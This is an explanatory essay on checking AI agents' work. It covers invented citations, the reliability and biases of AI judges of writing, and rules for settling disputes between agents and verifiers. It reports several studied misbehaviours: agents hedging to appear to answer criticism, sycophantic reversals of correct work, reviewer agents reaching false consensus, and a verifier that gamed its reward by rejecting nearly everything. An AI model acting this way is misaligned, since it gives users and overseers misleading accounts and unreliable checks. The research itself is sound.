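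Medicine has the same problem at a lower rate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 by early 2026. The study found 4,046 invented references, while another study, of four large paper collections, estimated about 147,000 for 2025 alone. The two studies covered different papers and one figure is an estimate, but a gap this large also suggests that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to count invented references.

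In the best-known legal case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer who had filed a brief containing fake cases generated by ChatGPT.

A simple look-up would have caught most of these. For a paper, the checker searches for the exact title, follows the DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), and compares the authors, journal and year with those in the reference. For a court case, the checker looks up the case number and opens the decision. Comparing the details matters because an invented reference can combine a real title with the wrong authors. The errors that a fresh AI session missed in Song's paper were of this kind.

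When a reference look-up fails, the reference should be checked more closely before anyone makes an accusation. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 464 suspicious references in computing education papers, but careful manual checking confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, a large annual conference in the field, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

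An agent can check the web addresses it cites before handing over its report. Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line program that tests whether an address works and whether a web archive has a copy. Over 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of the addresses, often because a site blocked it, but most of those sampled were live. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds.

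A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. An agent that has to remove a dead link could replace it with any live page on the topic, and the report would look better without being more accurate.

### When the source itself is wrong

If the helmet study miscounted injuries, the agent would report its figure accurately and the verifier would confirm it, even if the two were independent in every other way, because both relied on the same study. Huang and colleagues argue that checking claims only against their citations treats support from one text as support from the wider research, and misses sources that are outdated, disputed or selectively chosen.

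The reference source can also be wrong. Among the 30 PerplexityAI facts that Min and colleagues re-examined, one was that the film *Kick* had brought its director several debut awards. The same claim appeared in Wikipedia's text, but Wikipedia's table listed only one award, and the news article cited in the text didn't support the larger number. A verifier that checked only the Wikipedia sentence would have passed the claim.

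An independent search helps only if it reaches independent evidence. Suppose a news agency drops "among children" from the helmet result and ten websites copy the story. A verifier that reads the top three search results could see the same mistake three times and count it as strong support. The verifier should trace each page to the figure's origin and treat all ten as one source. For an important claim, it should also look for corrections to the study and other studies with their own data. If the city is about to base a law on the 30 percent figure, someone who understands injury statistics should check how the study produced it.

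## Can a verifier judge the quality of writing?

The helmet report could be of little use to the official who asked for it even if every claim were true and properly cited. It might run to two pages instead of one, leave the answer until the end, or read like a form letter. A verifier can check the length by counting and can grade the placement of the answer against written criteria. It can only give an opinion on whether the report reads like a form letter, unless someone has said what the reader wants.

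| Kind of requirement | Examples | If the verifier fails the page and the agent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Length, required sections, house style | One of them has made a mistake, or the rule leaves a case open, such as whether the source list counts towards the one page |
| Rubric | Clarity, structure, whether the evidence bears out the conclusion | Either could be wrong, or they read the criterion differently, and the disputed passage usually shows which |
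| Preference | Voice, originality | They like different things, and neither is wrong |

A simple program can check the rules. The rest of this section is about the other two.

### Turning "is this good?" into smaller questions

A rubric's author first decides who will read the text and why. They then list that reader's needs as criteria and describe what would meet each one. The grader judges each criterion separately and cites the passage that supports the grade.

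Suppose the agent has corrected the 30 percent sentence to say "among children", but the page still ends with "Helmet laws reduce head injuries among cyclists." Two graders apply this rubric:

| Criterion | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| The first paragraph answers the official's question | Met | Met |
| A reader without training in statistics can follow every sentence | Met | Met |
| Each paragraph deals with one point | Met | Met |
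| The page mentions the main evidence against its conclusion | Not met | Not met |
| The evidence supports the conclusion | Met | Not met |

Grader A passes the last item because injuries fell after the law, while Grader B fails it because the figure covers only children and the conclusion covers everyone. Scores of 7 and 6 out of ten would not have shown what they disagreed about. Here they disagree about one sentence because the criterion is vague. If it had been "The evidence covers everyone the conclusion covers", both would have failed the page, and the agent could have fixed it by limiting the last sentence to children.

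Rubrics help AI judges more with some kinds of writing than others. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' preferences between long documents with those of experts. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47 to 71 percent. On creative writing, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose only from 53 to 57 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 58 percent.

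The rubric raised GPT-5.2's score from 42 to 72 percent when it ranked scientific surveys by structure, but lowered it from 33 to 20 percent when it ranked them by content. GLM-5.1 also improved on structure (69 to 73 percent) and got worse on content (75 to 65 percent). A judge can tell from the text alone whether a survey's sections are in a sensible order, but it needs to know the field to tell whether the survey covers the right work. The surveys covered only 41 topics, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

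Creativity can also be graded with a rubric. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, for example, splits it into separate pass-or-fail tests. According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), graders agree moderately on the individual tests and strongly on the total. A writer who fails one test therefore has more reason to contest the result than a writer who fails most of them.

### AI judges that mark low

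Several AI judges can agree on a grade that people wouldn't give. In September 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared four AI judges on samples from seven public datasets that people had already graded. Three were inexpensive language models, and the fourth was Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. An October revision added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

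One dataset, ELLIPSE, contains essays by English learners, which raters graded on a five-level scale for qualities such as grammar. The table shows how often each judge's grade exactly matched the raters' grade. The decision models have two figures because the team asked them the question in two ways.

| Judge | Same grade as the raters |
|---|---|
| Jev | 13.4% and 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% |
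| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% |
| Decider | 47.1% and 51.0% |
| One human rater, compared with the others | 51.4% |

Jev and the language models were too strict. The raters put 36.3 percent of their grades in the top two levels, while none of these four judges put more than 4.2 percent there.

Researchers usually measure agreement on graded levels with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It penalises large gaps more than small ones. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives 0.70 as the level automated scoring generally has to exceed in practice. On the essays, Jev and the language models averaged 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human raters. The human raters reached 0.50 among themselves, which is also below 0.70.

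The team had seven sets of items with graded levels, including dialogues and chatbot replies as well as the essays. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the raters. On six, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than people did.

One possible reason is that the raters followed conventions that the judges' criteria left out. The paper cites earlier work in which AI essay graders penalised small mistakes that people overlooked, as a teacher might overlook a learner's mistakes. This explanation is tentative because the team thought of it after seeing the errors. It also doesn't explain why the Decider came so close to the raters on the same criteria.

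Rounding accounts for some of the gap on the essays. The raters' average fell halfway between two levels for 46.8 percent of the grades, and the team rounded these up. That raised the human grades by about 0.23 of a level on average (0.468 × 0.5), half of the 0.46 by which one of the Decider's two versions appeared to mark low.

When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50 percent of the time. A writing agent therefore has some grounds to contest a low grade even when three AI judges agree on it.

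### Agreement with experts, and among them

An AI judge's agreement with experts means little without a figure for how well the experts agree with each other. Three studies report both:

- In *PRBench* (2025), AI judges and experts decided whether answers to professional questions met yes-or-no criteria.
- In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and human experts chose the better of two AI-written research reports.
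- *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the scores that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human reviewers gave to 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference.

| Study | Measure | AI judge with a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Kappa | 0.60 (two best judges) | 0.59 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same choice | 68% | 58% |
| *Stop Automating Peer Review* | Correlation | 0.15 | 0.14 |

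In all three, the AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. Agreement between experts looks like a ceiling, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose each expert independently picks the choice that most experts would make 70 percent of the time. Two experts then agree when both pick it or both miss it:

two experts agree = 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

A judge that always picked the experts' majority choice would agree with each expert 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 came close at 68 percent, and it matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs of reports. With only 10 pairs, though, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 68 percent figure runs from 54 to 80 percent.

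The same calculation gives a target for judging scientific papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analysed reviews of 26,731 submissions and found that two reviewers agreed 61 percent of the time about which of two papers was better. On the same assumptions, a judge that always picked the majority view would agree with a single reviewer about 73 percent of the time.

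The two AI reviewers in the ICLR data may share preferences that the human reviewers don't have, although 60 papers are too few to be sure. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers. If the models were judging the same quality as the humans, only more consistently, their expected correlation with a human reviewer would be √(0.49 × 0.14), or about 0.26. GPT-5.1 reached 0.26, but Claude had only 0.12, and the correlation for both models' scores pooled together was 0.15.

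*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI-written literature reviews. Two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70 percent of the time on every quality they graded, even the ones where they matched the experts poorly. Differences in taste can't easily explain the mismatch, because the experts agreed with one another 86 percent of the time about a review's overall usefulness.

AI and human readers agree most on qualities that require the least knowledge of a field. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 differed from human reviewers on a paper's presentation by as much as the reviewers differed from each other. On its contribution to the field, the gap was 31 percent larger. DeepSeek also rated the papers higher than people did, whereas most of the AI judges in the essay study marked lower. No single adjustment corrects for all AI judges, so a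 team has to compare its own judge with people on its own kind of text.

### Short stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 stories by people from an online writing forum with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and one AI judge, an open model, rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. The human readers saw little difference and rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge rated them higher on all 11. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so it couldn't rank the AI stories against each other on those six.

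The judge also ranked the human stories differently than the human readers did. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.01 for surprise and only 0.31 for elaboration, where they agreed most. People's creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated mostly with its ratings for elaboration, which may reflect length and detail. These results come from a single judge, and the human and AI stories answered different prompts, so the size of the judge's preference for AI stories is uncertain.

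*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested AI judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, matched in length and free of obvious errors so that the judges could not rely on those clues. In each pair, at least two of three trained annotators had preferred the same text. Fourteen judges picked that text 53.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The abstract gives 81.8 percent for models trained to reason before scoring, but only the best of the three reached that figure, and only in English. Across the two languages tested, the three averaged about 65 percent.

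Chen and colleagues used part of this collection for their creative-writing test, so their figures of 53 to 58 percent show that newer models haven't solved the problem. This may be because the annotators' scale separates "creative" texts from those that are competent but "predictable and lacking in originality", and to tell them apart a judge has to know what readers would find predictable.

### Length, order and familiar style

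*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes how to test an AI judge for irrelevant preferences. The tester has the judge compare two copies of the same text to see whether order affects its verdict. To check the effect of length, the tester has it compare a text with an expanded version. The judge should call a tie in both tests, so a consistent preference is a bias.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) gives recent figures on how the order and length of answers affect model judges, although many of the judges it tested are small or old models. When the same two answers were shown in both orders, the judges picked whichever came first in 18.9 percent of English comparisons and whichever came second in 2.2 percent. When human annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers much more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured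 them slightly less than people did.

Both biases have partial remedies. The team can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. A fixed length, like the official's one page, stops an agent from winning by padding.

An AI judge's bias towards its own writing is harder to remove. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and judges favoured answers from related models by about as much as their own. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias, which fits the earlier finding by Khullar and colleagues that telling a model who wrote some code barely changes its rating.

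Some research finds a less clear effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sums up the studies since 2024 as showing a small, mixed bias that comes largely from style. In one of them, when quality was equal, eight of 20 judges favoured their own text and nine favoured other models' text. In another, rewriting both answers in the same style cut the bias by a third to a half. A judge can also prefer its own answers because they are right, which was mostly why strong judges did so on tasks with a known solution.

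Comparing AI judges with each other can't reveal a preference they all share, such as one for the way models write. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, compared each of its three judges' scores with the average of the other two and found bias mainly in Google's judge. It notes that its method has this limit. Detecting a shared preference requires human readers, as in the test with short stories.

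### Two research papers that their judges rejected

Quality matters most in long work that no test can evaluate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and more money for computing. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

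The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and typeset their papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data unprincipled and the conclusions unsupported, and one author called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The agents' verifiers were three outside AI tools, which reviewed the drafts, and a separate session that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The separate session never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and it found many of the faults that the authors later raised. For example, both the session and the human reviewer objected that one agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied.

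But the AI reviews listed such serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Experts also find it difficult to judge how much a fault matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who rated comments on papers in *Nature*-family journals agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 60 percent on how significant it was. Some of that difference arises because they rated significance on three levels and correctness on two.

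The agents also responded badly to criticism they had understood. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of collecting better data or changing direction. This nominally answered the reviewer's objection but left the research as weak as before. It also made the prose worse, and the AI reviewer itself flagged a 40-line block of hedging. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

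These results can't show that the AI reviewer was a good judge. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and testing the reviewer's judgment would require some good papers. The human reviewers also weren't blind, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way.

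Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. A program that counts pages would have caught this fault without any judgment of the writing.

### What repeated revision does to prose

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of AI papers ten times each, telling it to improve the writing and keep the content. They measured each change by edit distance, the share of characters that differ between two versions. With the randomness turned down, the first pass changed about 6 percent of the text and the tenth changed almost nothing. After an average of 2.6 passes, an abstract reached a version that the model left unchanged.

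Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the last one every time, giving it full marks for clarity and style. No person read the versions, so the result could reflect a preference the two models share. The abstracts' authors didn't check whether the meaning had stayed the same.

The experiment shows that each abstract stabilizes, but not that the abstracts became more like each other, which would require comparing them across authors. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews studies that made such comparisons. In one, people who wrote essays with a model's help produced less varied arguments as a group. In another, access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other.

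In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own style. The edited texts were less like one another than the raw drafts were, but more alike than what the same people wrote unaided.

These studies concern AI help with writing, and none isolates the effect of repeated critique. To keep critique from making stories uniform, *LLM Review* (2026) proposes that several agents comment on each other's stories, then revise without seeing each other's revisions. However, it used GPT-4o to grade the stories' creativity, and the results with short stories give little reason to trust such grades.

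For now, one or two rounds of revision seem enough for style. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly revised its own answers, the revisions stopped helping after the first pass, though it tested question answering, not prose. Further rounds make more sense when a reviewer finds a new fault, such as a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

### Can anyone be right about taste?

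Suppose the verifier calls the helmet report's opening dull and the agent replies that it is suitably plain. They can agree on every fact about the opening and still disagree about whether it's dull, because "dull" describes a reader's reaction and readers differ. On this view, a verifier can't be right about taste, and a panel of verifiers only shows which taste is more common.

One reply is that the verifier can judge whether the page suits a particular reader. Suppose an official has ten minutes to read it, no training in statistics and a decision to make about a law. Putting the answer in the last paragraph makes the page worse for that official, whatever anyone thinks of its style. Someone can test this judgment by giving the page to a few people in a similar position for ten minutes, then asking what it concludes and for whom. If they all answer correctly, the verifier was wrong to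 object.

A verifier can judge the quality of writing only after someone has chosen the intended reader. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) had an AI judge score texts for novelty and for whether their expressions made sense in context. The novelty scores predicted the preferences of both expert writers and ordinary readers, but the scores for making sense predicted only those of ordinary readers. A verifier that relied on the scores for making sense could therefore misjudge what expert writers prefer, even if it was right about ordinary readers.

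How much each criterion counts is also a choice. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers graded Korean essays with a rubric, and all three gave the essays from each of four AI models a higher average total than the students' essays, by 9 to 31 points. The readers agreed less about creativity and natural phrasing, and on creative expression the students received one more favourable rating than one of the models. The total could suit a teacher who wants tidy essays, but a teacher who wants students to develop a voice would need to give creativity and natural phrasing more weight.

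The reply does narrow the question from taste to usefulness. A dry version and a lively version of the helmet report could serve the official equally well, and the rubric would give no reason to prefer either. If the official supplies three earlier reports in a style they like, a verifier can judge which version is closer to that style. If the official has no preference, the verifier should label its comment on style as a suggestion and pass the page.

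## How should a disagreement be settled?

If a reviewer rejects the Easter function and the agent insists that the code is correct, the project needs a rule for deciding between them. The table compares five such rules, and many systems use more than one.

| Rule | How it works | The error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Nothing goes ahead until the verifier passes it | The agent changes correct work to satisfy a false alarm |
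| Overruling with reasons | The agent can reject a finding if it explains why | The agent talks its way past a real fault |
| Adjudication | Both sides argue and a third party decides | The more persuasive side wins |
| Vote | Several verifiers judge the work and the majority decides | Verifiers with the same gap outvote the one that is right |
| New evidence | A check that either side can repeat decides | The check is wrong or irrelevant, or a real fault survives because nobody can demonstrate it |

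The earlier verifier flagged 22 of 100 pull requests, of which 14 were wrong and 8 were right. If the verifier has a veto, the agent must rework all 22 and may break some of the 8. If the agent can overrule the verifier, it may leave those 8 unchanged, but it also believed the other 14 were right and may defend them too.

Overruling the verifier is safer if the rule limits what counts as a reason. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for reviewing research code, lets authors appeal against an AI reviewer by pointing to the file, log or setting that corrects its reading. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), a model playing the author has to answer each criticism of a scientific paper with evidence from that paper. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the finding instead, by having other agents try to disprove each suspected bug before anyone reports it.

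### Why reproducible evidence beats argument

If the reviewer writes "run it for 2480" instead of three paragraphs about distant years, anyone can run that test in a few seconds, and the maintainer doesn't have to follow the reasoning and decide whether to trust it. The result also doesn't depend on how well either side writes.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a verifier called Arbiter to supply this kind of evidence. It reads a programming-contest problem and one program, runs its own tests, and gives a verdict. For a suspected wrong answer, crash or timeout, it also supplies an input meant to trigger the failure. A separate system checks that the input obeys the problem's limits and that the program fails on it.

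One valid input that makes a program fail is enough to reject it, even if the program has passed every official test. Failing to find such an input doesn't show that the program is right. When two programs give different answers to the same input, the difference doesn't show which is wrong, so a reviewer needs something besides a second program to settle the dispute.

When Deng and colleagues rewarded the verifier only for correct verdicts, it almost stopped testing, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Since 85 percent of the training programs were faulty, it could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its accuracy on a separate set stayed between 56 and 58 percent. They then made three quarters of the reward for a rejection depend on finding an input that broke the program. After this training, the verifier, called Arbiter, could find such inputs for 63 percent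 of faulty programs, up from 41 percent, and its verdicts on one set of contest problems were right 87 percent of the time, up from 71 percent.

It still couldn't break more than a third of the faulty programs, so a team that dismissed every finding that lacked a failing input would let many real faults through. The tests can also be wrong. In *AdverMCTS* (2026), where one model writes code and another writes tests to break it, the tests wrongly failed about 16 percent of correct programs.

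A reproduction can also be accurate and still leave the dispute open. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 232 reviews in which Claude 5.5 models rejected a patch, 216 of which included a concrete failing case or command. In 27 of the rejections, the study classed the patch as correct. Of these, 18 described a real defect that the official fix shares, 5 described a real defect outside the request, and only one described a defect that doesn't occur. The exact split is uncertain because the people classifying the findings often disagreed about which ones went beyond the request.

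To settle most of these 27 cases, the two sides would have had to agree on whether the patch was supposed to fix the defect. Quilt suggests letting a reviewer read anything but block only the work under review. Faults found elsewhere would go into a queue that someone is responsible for.

*PROBE* (2026), a study of bug-finding agents, gives its adjudicator rules to avoid both confirming false bugs and rejecting real ones. Even if a finding has a working demonstration, the adjudicator must check whether the code can be reached and how it behaves before confirming the bug. To reject a finding, it must point to concrete code. It can't reject a finding just because there is no demonstration, but in that case it can confirm the bug only with low confidence.

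### A dispute over the date function

The reviewer runs the Easter function for 2480, gets 2 May, and reports that the code always adds 13 days to the Julian date. The agent replies that the calendars are 13 days apart, that the function gives the right date for 2024, and that every test passes. The agent's claims are all true today, so a reviewer that considered only the reply might drop the finding.

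The reviewer first has to show that 2480 is a valid input, which is true because users can pick any year up to 2500. Then it has to show that 2 May is the wrong date for Easter that year. Easter always falls on a Sunday, and 2 May 2480 is a Thursday, so the agent can confirm the error with any calendar. The published table of feast dates gives the correct date, 5 May.

The agent replaces the fixed 13 days with the correct gap for each year. The reviewer reruns 2480, then 2024 to check that the fix hasn't broken a correct date, and 2100 because it is the first year in which 13 days is too few for Easter. These three dates go into the test suite, and the reviewer closes the finding.

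If the reviewer had asked for 19 April, the Julian date, running the function wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because the maintainer decides which calendar to use. A complaint about the year 3000 might describe a real fault, but the program doesn't offer that year, so the complaint belongs in the queue.

### A dispute over a citation

The verifier reports that the helmet study gives the 30 percent figure for children only. The agent answers that the study is the most thorough evaluation of the law and appeared in a respected journal. The answer sounds strong but doesn't mention the age group.

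*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a test of whether AI adjudicators notice replies like this. The adjudicator reads reviewers' comments on a scientific paper and the authors' replies, then marks each concern as resolved, partly resolved, not resolved or deflected. It must not treat fluent writing as evidence, or take a reviewer's later statement that they are satisfied as proof. By these rules, the agent deflected the concern.

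The adjudicator therefore asks both sides for the passage they rely on. A quotation is good evidence only if the other side can also read the text around it. Suppose the agent quotes a 30 percent fall in head injuries from the study's abstract, and the verifier quotes a results table headed "Cyclists under 15". Both quotations are accurate, but the adjudicator opens the study and finds that they refer to the same result and that the age group is missing from the abstract.

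The agent changes the sentence to "Head injuries among children fell by 30 percent", and the verifier checks it against the table. The page's conclusion relies on the same figure, so the agent must also limit the conclusion to children before the concern is resolved. If the agent had replaced the study with another, the verifier would have had to check the new source from the beginning.

### When the agent gives in to a mistaken complaint

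*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) measured how often five Gemini models abandoned correct work. In one experiment, the models judged whether a finished patch met each requirement, then received a complaint that cited no failing case and judged again. They changed their judgments on 12.2 percent of the requirements that the patch did meet (744 of 6,074). Their confidence fell by about as much on met requirements as on unmet ones, so the complaint didn't help them tell the two apart.

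Bui proposes that the agent write a private list of its main claims, with its evidence and confidence for each, before it reads any criticism. If the agent was confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If it was confident and the complaint is specific, it tests that case and changes the work only if the test shows an error. If it wasn't confident, it fixes the part that a specific complaint identifies, or asks a question if the complaint is vague.

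| Experiment | Wrong response to a mistaken complaint | Ordinary agent | Agent with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a patch | Calls a met requirement unmet | 12.2% | 0.02% |
| Coding over several turns | Makes an unnecessary edit | 56–80% | 23–50% |
| Finished patch, scored by hidden tests | Breaks a requirement that the patch met | 9–21% | 0–9% |
| Reports and calculations | Spoils a draft that passed | 54.7% | 12.0% |

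Many of the unnecessary edits did no measurable harm. In one set of coding sessions, Gemini 3.8 Flash edited its code after 80 percent of the mistaken complaints but broke a working requirement after only 5 percent. On reports, Gemini 3.5 Flash spoiled all 15 sound drafts and Gemini 4.0 Argon spoiled none, though Argon still made unnecessary edits after 58 percent of mistaken complaints about code.

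The agent has to write the list before the criticism arrives. When it wrote the same list afterwards, it still spoiled 45.3 percent of the sound reports. Telling agents to stand firm is a poor substitute because it makes them ignore real faults too. Given such instructions on unfinished code, Gemini 3.5 Flash made no edit in response to 54 to 70 percent of valid bug reports. With the list, it attempted a fix for all 11 valid bug reports it received. On written reports, agents with the list repaired 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 for ordinary agents.

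Bui, who works at Google, tested only Google's models, and other models played the users. The simulated users' mistaken complaints were usually short and included no failing case. A reviewer's detailed but wrong explanation might be harder to resist.

Agents can also damage sound code when nobody claims it is wrong. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) repeatedly asked coding agents to refactor the same code (reorganise it without changing what it does). No model declined on the first turns, and even the most restrained one rewrote about eight times as much code as the original contained before it stopped. A verifier that always finds something to improve could have the same effect.

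*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tests whether the final program is correct, and counts the programs that a review repaired separately from those it broke. Counting accepted comments would hide the broken programs.

### When the verifier gives in to a confident reply

A verifier can also abandon a correct judgment. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. In one condition, the challenge came as the user's next message. In another, the model judged the two answers side by side.

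| How the model met the rival answer | Abandoned a right answer | Abandoned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal message with the answer alone | 16% | 32% |
| Formal message with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% |
| Side by side with its own answer | 31% | 56% |

A casual assertion with no reasons persuaded the models more than a full argument did. They always gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and the difference was greatest, at about 25 points, when they compared the answers side by side. Seven of the eight models were also less likely to give up a right answer when comparing side by side than when the full argument came as a user's message, while GPT-4o mini was more likely to.

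This suggests that a team shouldn't send the agent's reply to the reviewer as the next message in the same conversation. It can instead give the finding and the reply together to a fresh session, as two positions to compare. However, the experiment used older models, and they were defending their own answers to short questions, not a finding about someone else's code.

### A coder, a reviewer and a critic

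*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, August 2026) reports that a verifier gave in during code review. The paper's system uses separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for three roles. A coder writes the program, a reviewer looks for faults, and a critic checks whether each fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. None of them may edit the code until the reviewer and critic agree.

On 105 programming problems, the system solved 87 percent. The coder alone solved 77 percent, as did a coder with one reviewer. A five-agent system, in which three reviewers judged separately and a fourth combined their reviews, solved 82 percent, which is about five fewer problems than the 87 percent system solved.

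The same design did worst when Qiu and Gill compared its reviews of 100 real pull requests with human reviewers' comments. Its F1 was 45.7 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug. In another, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful findings and added one of its own.

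Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The agents agree without enough evidence, and readers may mistake the result for independent confirmation. The protocol contributes to this by keeping the two agents talking until they agree.

Qiu and Gill changed only the instructions. The critic can now agree with a finding, disagree by citing code that contradicts it, or raise a concern without such code. If the critic raises a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms the bug or rules it out. A confident reply alone can no longer end the dispute. F1 rose to 53.3 percent, the highest of the methods tested. But they had designed the change after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on other pull requests could be smaller.

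In a third test, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the system solved 75.2 percent and Claude Code alone solved 71.6 percent, but the system used about 4.5 times as many tokens. For one problem in Matplotlib, a plotting library, the critic corrected the reviewer's first diagnosis, and only this system fixed the underlying cause. For a problem in Astropy, an astronomy library, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function separately. The critic didn't reject the question as outside the request, so the coder added code to handle that case. The patch then failed the hidden tests, although the coder alone had solved the problem with a smaller patch.

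### Debate or a vote?

Debate takes extra computation that a team could use to get more independent verdicts. In the usual research set-up, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A vote then decides the final answer.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five copies of a small model with a simple vote on their first answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests.

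| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine forms of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote among five, without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did better than debate and used less compute, since it skipped the later rounds. For Qwen, however, the vote's lead came from the two calculation tests. On the other five tests, the best form of debate was about 1 point ahead on average.

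Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a model of how beliefs change. Suppose an agent's belief is a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which gives it a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. It hears one answer from another agent with the same tally and adds 1 to that side. Its chance of being right becomes 4/6 if it heard the right answer and 3/6 if it heard the wrong one:

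expected chance after the exchange = 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

In Choi and colleagues' model, debate may make an agent more or less likely to be right, but on average its chance of being right doesn't change. The model counts every answer as one vote, whatever reasons come with it. That assumption doesn't fit a dispute in which one side produces an input that makes the code fail, because the input gives the other side a reason to move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues got better results when they changed the debate so that correct answers had more influence.

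Studies that match the budgets of debate and voting mostly find that debate has no advantage. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three small models with a vote over nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three of the tests, but had no advantage over the vote. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because the models had to reread each other's messages.

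Through debate, teams of different models overturned 63.7 percent of the majority answers that were wrong in the first round, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models. Most corrections came in the first exchange. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its many wins and losses mostly cancelled out.

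*MADIAVE* (2025) found debate slightly more accurate than a majority vote on a different kind of task, inferring product attributes that are not stated. With ten model calls each, debate was right 87.9 percent of the time and a majority vote 86.7 percent.

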